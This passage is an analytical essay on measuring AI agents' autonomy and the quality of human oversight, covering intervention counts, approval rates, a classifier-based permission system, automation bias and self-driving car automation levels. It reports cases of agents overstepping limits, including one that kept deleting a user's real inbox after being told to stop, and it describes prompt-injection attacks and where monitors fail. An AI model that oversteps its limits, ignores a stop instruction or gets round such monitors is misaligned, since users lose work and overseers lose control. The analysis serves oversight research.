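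Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how well people oversee agents separately from how much AI research the agents perform. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the company's own figure for the amount of research. Separating the two makes sense because an agent can lead a project under close supervision or carry out somebody else's plan with no supervision.

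### Asking only when a policy requires it

All these counts depend on when each product asks for approval. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, instead count the approvals that a fixed security policy would require. The policy protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

Besides recording who may read each piece of data, their software labels it as trusted or untrusted. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is untrusted too. The check before each tool call works as follows:

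- If the call has no important consequences, it goes ahead.
- If the call is consequential, it goes ahead only if the agent has not been exposed to untrusted data.
- If the call sends data to somebody, it can also go ahead when every recipient has permission to read that data.
- If the call fails the check, the software blocks it or asks a person.

An agent can avoid exposure to untrusted text by leaving it unopened. The software stores the text under a label, and the agent can pass the text to a tool or to a separate, isolated model without reading it. Once the agent opens the text, every later consequential action needs approval, except for permitted data transfers.

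Let *v*(*τ*) be the number of calls in a run *τ* that fail the check. For *n* tasks, where *τᵢ* is the agent's run on task *i*, the two measures are

HITL load = Σ *v*(*τᵢ*), summed over the tasks that the agent completes, and

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(*τᵢ*) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with 0, 1 and 5 interventions, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is 6, its TCR@0 is 25 per cent, its TCR@1 is 50 per cent and its TCR@5 is 75 per cent.

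HITL load ignores failed tasks because a person would probably refuse some requests and give up on a run that was making no progress, so an agent can lower its load by failing more often. TCR@*k* avoids this problem because failed tasks stay in the denominator.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. These are the results with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model:

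| Agent | When it needs a person | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with the policy | Only when a call fails the check | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | The same, but it can leave untrusted text unopened | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | The same, but it also knows the policy and can ask the user to trust a document | about 17 | 59.1% |

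The first two agents completed the same share of tasks, so the policy alone removed about a third of the interventions without reducing the work completed. With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia's load was roughly half of FIDES's (19.2 against 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent against 75.7).

The second benchmark, WASP, uses copies of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and an attacker has planted instructions on the page. Across four models and both sites, the basic agent needed an average of 1 to 3.65 approvals per task, and the attacks diverted it in 15 to 61 per cent of tests. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded, because neither task requires reading the untrusted text. On tasks that do require it, some interventions are usually unavoidable.

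### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to complete a ten-item to-do list that arrived in an email. Each item requires a consequential action. Because the email is untrusted, the user has to approve all ten actions if the agent simply opens it. The agent can instead ask the user to endorse the email, meaning to declare it trustworthy, and then complete all ten items without asking again.

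The count falls from ten to one, although the agent does the same things in both cases. If the user would have approved every action anyway, the agent's retained autonomy doesn't change.

The endorsement matters much more if the user would have checked each action. Suppose the agent misreads the seventh item and is about to pay the wrong supplier. A user who approves each action separately sees the payment and can refuse it, but a user who vouched for the email before the agent started never sees the payment. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their policy can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, because it does not detect a model's own mistakes.

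Both measures also assume an ideal reviewer, who approves every harmless request an agent makes while completing a task and stops every attack. This keeps the comparison between agents fair, but the results give little indication of how much a real reviewer would decide.

### Initiative and consultation

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, the supply-chain proposal from July 2026, also uses logs but counts tasks instead of tool calls. If an agent works on *N* tasks, creates *N_I* of them itself and consults somebody about *N_C*, then

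initiative rate = *N_I* / *N*, consultation rate = *N_C* / *N*, and

autonomy score = *w*₁ × initiative rate + *w*₂ × (1 − consultation rate),

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1.

The score depends heavily on how finely an agent divides its work. Suppose an agent receives three tasks, adds three of its own and consults the user about one of the six. With equal weights, its score is 0.67. If it had split the same work into 27 tasks of its own instead of three and still consulted the user once, its score would have been 0.93.

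The researchers tested the score in the beer distribution game, a standard simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep enough stock at low cost. Language-model agents ran all four companies for ten simulated weeks. In 240 runs, the researchers varied one company's instructions from "the user should be in charge at all times" to full independence. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear relationship for the other two companies. They conclude that autonomy is separate from capability.

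The simulated user in these runs was a function that always answered "approved". This kept the user's answers from affecting the results, but it also meant that consulting the user could not change an outcome. The agents' scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, even though the user never blocked a decision.

### Disengagements in self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars had already found that intervention counts had limits. From 2014, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the automated system fails and switches off, or when the safety driver has to take over to keep the car safe. Commentators ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

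In the companies' reports for 2019, Baidu averaged 18,050 miles per disengagement and Waymo averaged 13,219. But Baidu's average came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, while Waymo's came from 110 in about 1.45 million miles. Baidu would have fallen behind Waymo with three more disengagements over the same distance.

Waymo and its competitor Cruise publicly criticised the measure in 2020. It treated a mile on a quiet suburban road the same as a mile in central San Francisco. Companies also had to judge for themselves which takeovers met the legal definition. The ranking created a dangerous incentive, because a company could improve its position by telling drivers to wait longer before taking the wheel.

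A takeover doesn't show that the car would otherwise have crashed. In a 2020 safety report covering 6.1 million miles in Arizona, Waymo simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not taken over. It found 29 simulated collisions or minor contacts, in addition to 18 real ones. Unlike a count of takeovers, such a simulation estimates how many collisions or contacts the overseer prevented, though its accuracy depends on how well it models the car and other road users.

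### Four reasons for a low count

Suppose an agent takes a thousand actions in a week and its overseer intervenes twice. We can't conclude from this count that the agent is highly autonomous, or that it is reliable enough to have more freedom, because at least four different situations could produce the same count.

Interventions may be rare because the overseer watches the agent work and, with good reason, agrees with nearly everything it does. Anthropic's internal figures fit this explanation, since success rose while interventions fell. In that case, how much the agent decides depends on how she would respond to a worse proposal, and a week of good proposals provides little evidence about that.

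The task may also be easy. Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP because upvoting a post doesn't require reading it. The result wouldn't apply to an agent that has to act on what strangers write. An agent may fully control easy work and still have little influence over anything important.

Tight rules can also produce a low count of human interventions. An agent behind a strict filter could run all week without human help and still retain very little autonomy. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included an action that the auto mode classifier blocked. A count of human interventions would not include these blocks.

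Finally, the overseer may be absent, and then the agent retains almost all the autonomy that the rules allow. This is becoming more likely as agents produce more work than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

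Public records show a similar pattern. Amplifying's *Autonomy* index (2026), which is still a preview, examined 230 accepted code changes that agents had submitted to significant projects on GitHub, and found no human reviewer for 44.3 per cent of them. The developers who ran the agents may still have read some of that code carefully before it was submitted, but GitHub would have no record of that.

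## What a human approval contributes

A reviewer can answer every request and still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Executives who approve whatever a division proposes keep the formal authority, but the division has the real authority.

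### Formal and real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and her subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns what each project would bring with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever he proposes. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The probabilities are therefore

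*E* that the principal decides,

(1 − *E*)*e* that the subordinate decides, and

(1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) that there is no project.

Suppose an engineer works out for herself what one in five deployments would do, and her coding agent has something worth deploying 90 per cent of the time. She decides in 20 per cent of cases, the agent decides in 72 per cent, and nothing happens in 8 per cent. When *e* is close to 1, as it is for a very capable agent, the agent's real authority is roughly 1 − *E* and depends almost entirely on how often the engineer knows what she is approving.

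She could still refuse any of the other deployments, so she remains pivotal in the strict sense. But she has no basis for refusing one and accepting another, so the agent's choice determines what goes live.

Approving without checking can be sensible. In the model, the subordinate's favourite project always brings the principal some profit, while refusing it brings none. The marginal benefit of checking is (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *B* is her profit from her own favourite project and α is the share of that profit she can expect from his. This is 0.75*B* when α and *e* are both 0.5, but only 0.19*B* when both are 0.9. She therefore has less reason to check when the subordinate is better and his aims are closer to hers. Overload and urgency also increase his real authority.

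The assumption that proposals never do harm fits software agents poorly. If a good deployment is worth $100 and a bad one costs $50,000, approving deployments without reading them is profitable only when fewer than about one in 500 is bad. Aghion and Tirole note that formal authority still has some effect when a project could cause a loss, because an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the subordinate provides evidence that rules the loss out. For example, an engineer who doesn't read the code could still insist on seeing test results.

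### Approval rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an August article, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent and took it as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively. Neither article explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

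A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that a reviewer catches dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. One reviewer refuses all ten and 20 safe ones. Another refuses 30 safe ones and approves every dangerous one. Both approve 97 per cent of requests. A good reviewer should approve nearly everything if nearly everything is safe. In Anthropic's March tests, the auto mode classifier let through 99.6 per cent of harmless actions and stopped most of the dangerous ones.

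The rate also leaves out requests that never reach a person. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Aghion and Tirole write that anyone who counts how often a principal overrules her subordinate must correct for self-censorship, because he may not propose what he expects her to refuse. If an engineer has told her agent never to deploy on Fridays and it complies, the log will contain no refusals, even though her instruction determined what the agent did.

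A reviewer's contribution depends on how often she refuses dangerous actions and how often she refuses safe ones. If the two rates are equal, her refusals are unrelated to danger. Ordinary logs rarely show how often she refuses dangerous actions, since nobody has checked which of the approved actions were dangerous. An evaluator can measure this rate by planting actions known to be dangerous.

### The August 2026 test

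Anthropic ran such a test before it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated as part of a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, without the command ever running.

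The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught six, so both caught 137 and neither caught the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
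| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only some of the misses, because people missed more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random.

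With over a thousand testers, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the set-up might explain some of it. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, whereas a developer might look harder at a command that could destroy her own work. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. Its article gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this test, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100 per cent.

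Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. It compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or habits. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

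The classifier also did less well on real mistakes. In the March evaluation, it missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The sample was small, and some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, which shows that people working on their own projects do sometimes stop an agent.

### What reviewers see, and how far they trust it

People did much better in two other recent experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even an attentive reviewer who sees only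 the request has no reason to refuse.

Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Difference | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 points | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 s |
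| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 points | 33.2 s |

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the designer of the prompt helps set *E*. The last version's advantage over the full log is uncertain because each group had only 20 people and the adjusted estimate is compatible with no effect. People also took longer when they had more information, which matters to somebody who answers a hundred prompts a day.

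Real prompts are often closer to the first two rows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, often because users had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. The paper gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

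Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions. Their decisions varied by action. Of 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the people who approved an overreaching action probably did find it helpful.

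Several differences could explain why people did so much better here than in Anthropic's test. They read plain-language descriptions instead of commands, faced far fewer prompts, and saw an unwanted action every few minutes. A reviewer who has seen fifty harmless requests in a row has less reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow bad advice or overlook problems the system didn't flag. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

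*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 pathology assessments with AI advice. They changed a wrong answer to a correct one in 29 cases and a correct answer to a wrong one in 38, about 7 per cent of the total. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent but seemed to make them worse.

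The 7 per cent is not comparable with the 86 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right. The experts could also compare the advice with estimates they had already made, whereas someone can click "approve" without forming a view.

Distrust can do as much harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) recorded automation bias in 9.0 per cent of a sample of the American public and 3.9 per cent of West Point cadets, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, which is a reason to expect professional developers to do somewhat better than paid testers.

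Some laws and government policies nevertheless rely on human oversight without such evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do the oversight required of them. When people override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Green warns that requiring oversight creates a false sense of security and shifts blame to front-line staff. He proposes that institutions produce evidence that oversight works before they depend on it. Walter (2023) similarly argues for using human monitors only where they have been shown to prevent harm in the case at hand.

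### Interrupting, planning and setting rules

People can supervise an agent without approving each action, so poor results for approval prompts don't show that human oversight is useless. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without asking permission and the principal can stop him later at some cost, which she does only when the expected loss is greater. Experienced Claude Code users seem to work this way, since they approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often.

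A person may notice a problem in time and still be unable to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Monitoring may also depend on software to decide what people look at. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an AI system that examines the logs behind suspicious events and passes its analysis to the company's human security team. The team can catch a pattern of bad behaviour this way, but by then the action may already have taken effect.

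People can also review a plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users influence plans more than individual actions, although many rejections may be ordinary requests for changes unrelated to safety. A plan also leaves out details that matter later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, recommends that permission boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan.

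Users can also set rules in advance, but Yan's results suggest that they may still leave most decisions to the moment of action. Some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked about each action separately. These rates aren't directly comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. Overall, setting rules in advance blocked only about 40 per cent of unwanted actions. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the difference.

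### Meaningful human control

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a person might only press a button by reflex. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree that being "in the loop" is not enough and propose two necessary conditions, drawing on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their actions.

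The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave right answers for the wrong reason and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

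An approver who accepts whatever looks familiar will be right only as long as familiar-looking requests are safe. If she is supposed to provide control, her answer has to change when the action becomes dangerous. Planting a dangerous command among the requests tests whether it does. By this standard, most of Anthropic's testers did not provide control.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who approves a deployment would therefore need to know what the agent might have changed and accept that she is partly responsible for the result. If the agent's developers know its weaknesses but think she is responsible, while she accepts responsibility but overestimates the agent,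 nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

A person can be in control without acting just before the effect. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink and drive, and a developer who switches off all prompts may be responsible for what follows. The reasons a system responds to may also come from its designers or from lawmakers instead of its operator. An agent could therefore retain most of its decisions and still be under meaningful human control, if it responds reliably to the right reasons and somebody understands and answers for it. Retained autonomy instead measures who could have changed the outcome. Meaningful control also does not make an outcome good, since a commander may knowingly use a weapon for an unlawful attack.

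### When a classifier gives the approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced auto mode, told users that "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sandbox and the approval policy stay the same, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, "the difference is who reviews eligible escalation requests".

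In Claude Code, several parties share the decision. As Anthropic described it in March, fixed rules let the agent read files and edit its own project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which uses instructions that Anthropic wrote and a list of forbidden actions that operators can change. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reviews whatever the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't influence its decision with them.

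Where a rule plainly applies, whoever wrote the rule has still made the decision. In unclear cases, the decision depends on how the classifier interprets what the user meant. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were unclear cases. The classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history, which no person had decided to allow. The agent may have misread the instruction in the same way, in which case hiding its explanations from the classifier would not help.

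Replacing the human approver with a classifier can reduce the agent's retained autonomy even though it also reduces human involvement. In the August test, 86 per cent of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead with a person approving them, and 11 per cent with the classifier. The classifier would have greatly reduced the agent's power to do harm, with far less change to its power to take harmless actions. A blocked agent can look for another way to reach its goal, so the final effect of a block depends on what the agent tries next.

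Adding a person after the classifier would have helped little in that test, because people stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone who reads a few changes a week, and knows that each could bring down a service, may be far more careful than a tester clicking through a long session. The August test didn't measure how many dangerous changes such a reviewer would stop.

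## Levels of driving automation

Systems in which people and software share decisions, such as Claude Code's auto mode, are hard to describe briefly, and engineers have tried for almost fifty years to summarise them in a single number. The best-known scale, for cars, runs from Level 0 to Level 5, but an earlier one came from research on undersea vehicles.

### Ten levels, then four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Their scale has ten levels:

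- At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers a full set of options, then a shorter list, then a single suggestion.
- At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
- At levels 7 to 10, it acts alone. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, only if it chooses to at level 9, and never at level 10.

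At level 5 the computer needs the person's approval to act, and at level 6 the person has a short time to stop it. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts before the person hears about it, so it retains the same autonomy over that action at all four levels. These levels differ in how much the person learns, which can affect only what she does next.

A single level also hides differences between parts of the same job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, the coding agent that must ask before it deploys can find a fault and work out its cause alone, but its decision to deploy is at level 5. Rating the whole agent at level 5 would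 understate how much it does without help, while a rating of level 9 would ignore the fact that an engineer must approve the deployment.

Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it. A driver whose car steers itself does less with her hands but has to supervise the car. The levels for cars depend on such changes in the person's role.

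### How a feature gets its level

SAE International, an engineering association that publishes voluntary standards, first issued its levels in January 2014 in a document called J3016. It took most of them from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth for full automation. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains the method in detail. The September 2026 edition changes the short descriptions, including Level 2's, from "partial driving automation" to "driver support for steering AND speed" under continual supervision. The levels still depend on the role designers intend for each party.

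A level describes a single feature of a car. The same car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature and a Level 4 parking feature, and the level that applies at any moment depends on which feature is on. The levels cover only the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking, watching traffic and planning a lane change. They leave out where to go, when to leave and which route to take, so a car could reach Level 5 without any influence over its destination.

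To assign a level, the manufacturer first checks whether the driver or the feature controls steering and speed. If the driver controls both, the feature is Level 0. A feature counts as controlling steering or speed only if it does so continuously and responds to traffic. Ordinary cruise control is therefore Level 0, because it holds a set speed whatever is ahead. Automatic emergency braking is also Level 0, because it acts only for a moment. The rating doesn't reflect that the braking system may determine whether the car crashes, much as the F-16's collision-avoidance system saved its unconscious pilot. A feature that controls either steering or speed, but not both, is Level 1.

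If a feature controls both steering and speed, its level depends on who watches the road and responds to hazards. If the driver must do this, the feature is Level 2, even when she is outside the car. With some parking features, for example, she stands nearby and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself, and lets go to stop it if a dog runs into its path.

If the system also watches the road, someone or something must still take over when a part fails or the car is about to leave its operational design domain. At Level 3, this is a person, who doesn't have to watch the road but must take over when the car alerts her. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself, for example on the hard shoulder.

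Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the feature works. A Level 4 feature has a limited operational design domain, while a Level 5 feature can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. A Level 5 car may still pull over in a blizzard too severe for human drivers.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
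| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

A driver can take over immediately from a Level 1, 2 or 3 feature. A Level 4 or 5 feature may delay the takeover, for instance until the car has come out of a tight curve, and some cars have no steering wheel. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 can therefore remove a person's power to overrule the car, but it doesn't have to, so two cars rated Level 4 may differ in this respect.

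### Design intent and operating conditions

SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer chooses the level from its knowledge of the design, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. The level also doesn't depend on how people use the car. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as ready to take over. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, no matter how many disengagements she records.

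A level is therefore closer to permitted autonomy than to retained autonomy. If the driver of a Level 2 car watches a film, the car controls nearly all of the driving, but under the rating she is still the supervisor, like the engineer who approves deployments without opening them.

SAE International also treats the numbers as names, not as a ranking. Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 2, and there is no Level 2.5. People understandably read the levels as a ranking anyway, since nearly every step up the scale gives the system another task.

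A level also omits the range of conditions in which a feature works, and this omission is the easiest to miss. Roles and operating conditions are independent, but SAE International acknowledges that, for simplicity, its taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". Describing a feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurately therefore requires both its level and its operational design domain. For example, driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on courses closed to other traffic, but a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs much more advanced technology.

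A Level 4 vehicle may have fewer options than a Level 2 car. Suppose a Level 4 shuttle on a fixed course can only speed up, hold its speed or slow down. These three options give it log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment if each has a distinct result. A Level 2 car that can also move left, stay in its lane or move right has nine combinations, or 3.17 bits under the same condition. However, the car's driver may overrule any of its actions, while the shuttle's passengers may have no way to overrule it except an emergency stop.

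### Advice from a distance

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people who help the vehicles remotely. SAE International calls this remote driving if the person steers or brakes in real time, and doesn't count it as automation. In remote assistance, the person gives only information or advice, and the vehicle does all the driving. For example, if a car stops in front of a large object, an assistant might see through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. The car remains Level 4 no matter how often this happens. But if it is designed to rely sometimes on a remote person to take over after a failure, it is Level 3.

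In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Their answers differ on who decides:

- Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its cars ask for specific information and can use or reject the advice they receive. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to leave a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo said this had happened only in training.
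- Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. If nobody answers a truck's request, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.
- May Mobility's reply to Markey describes staff who suggest or approve choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. This is similar to an approval gate, except that the vehicle can still reject, adjust or delay what the person suggests.
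- Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

A car that can reject a remote assistant's advice may still follow wrong advice, as happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car that had stopped near a school bus sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff, which Markey has criticised, doesn't explain the mistake.

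The assistant was probably pivotal, since a "Yes" should have kept the car waiting. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the car had formal authority over the decision, but the assistant had real authority. A car asks for help when it can't resolve something, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. It may still be able to reject advice that conflicts with something it detects clearly, such as a pedestrian in front of it.

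The public doesn't know how often remote assistants make such decisions. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often they use remote assistance and how often a person's input changes the vehicle's driving plan. The second figure would be especially useful for estimating retained autonomy, because it separates advice that changed the plan from advice that only confirmed it. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Aurora answered that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that its rate keeps changing and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. That is a reasonable objection to ranking companies, but a company could still publish its own figure and explain how it was measured.

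Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how much of the time people could have been advising its cars. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. The cars drove about ten miles per ride, including any empty driving, so if each assistant helped one car at a time, the cars could have received advice for only a small part of their driving time. But an assistant can answer a yes-or-no question in seconds, so two minutes would be enough for several answers per ride, and even a few could matter a great deal if they concern the most dangerous situations.

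### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, which reduced what the cars could do without changing their level of automation. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a video showed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers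 who were holding back traffic.

Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars had used freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The regulator stopped freeway driving in the two Californian areas and Waymo stopped it in the other three, but the cars lost the same option in all five. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) adds that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026.

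The cars were at Level 4 throughout. Driving into a construction closure didn't lower their level, because a failure on the road doesn't change the role the designers intended. Losing the freeways didn't lower it either, because a Level 4 feature's operational design domain can be any size, as long as it is limited.

The effect on the cars' options could still be large. If three of a car's four usable routes to an airport include a freeway, the freeway restriction leaves one route, and the car's empowerment over the choice of route falls from 2 bits to 0. The car steers, brakes and watches traffic on the remaining streets exactly as before, so its measured retained autonomy falls only if the evaluator also counts the lost freeway routes.

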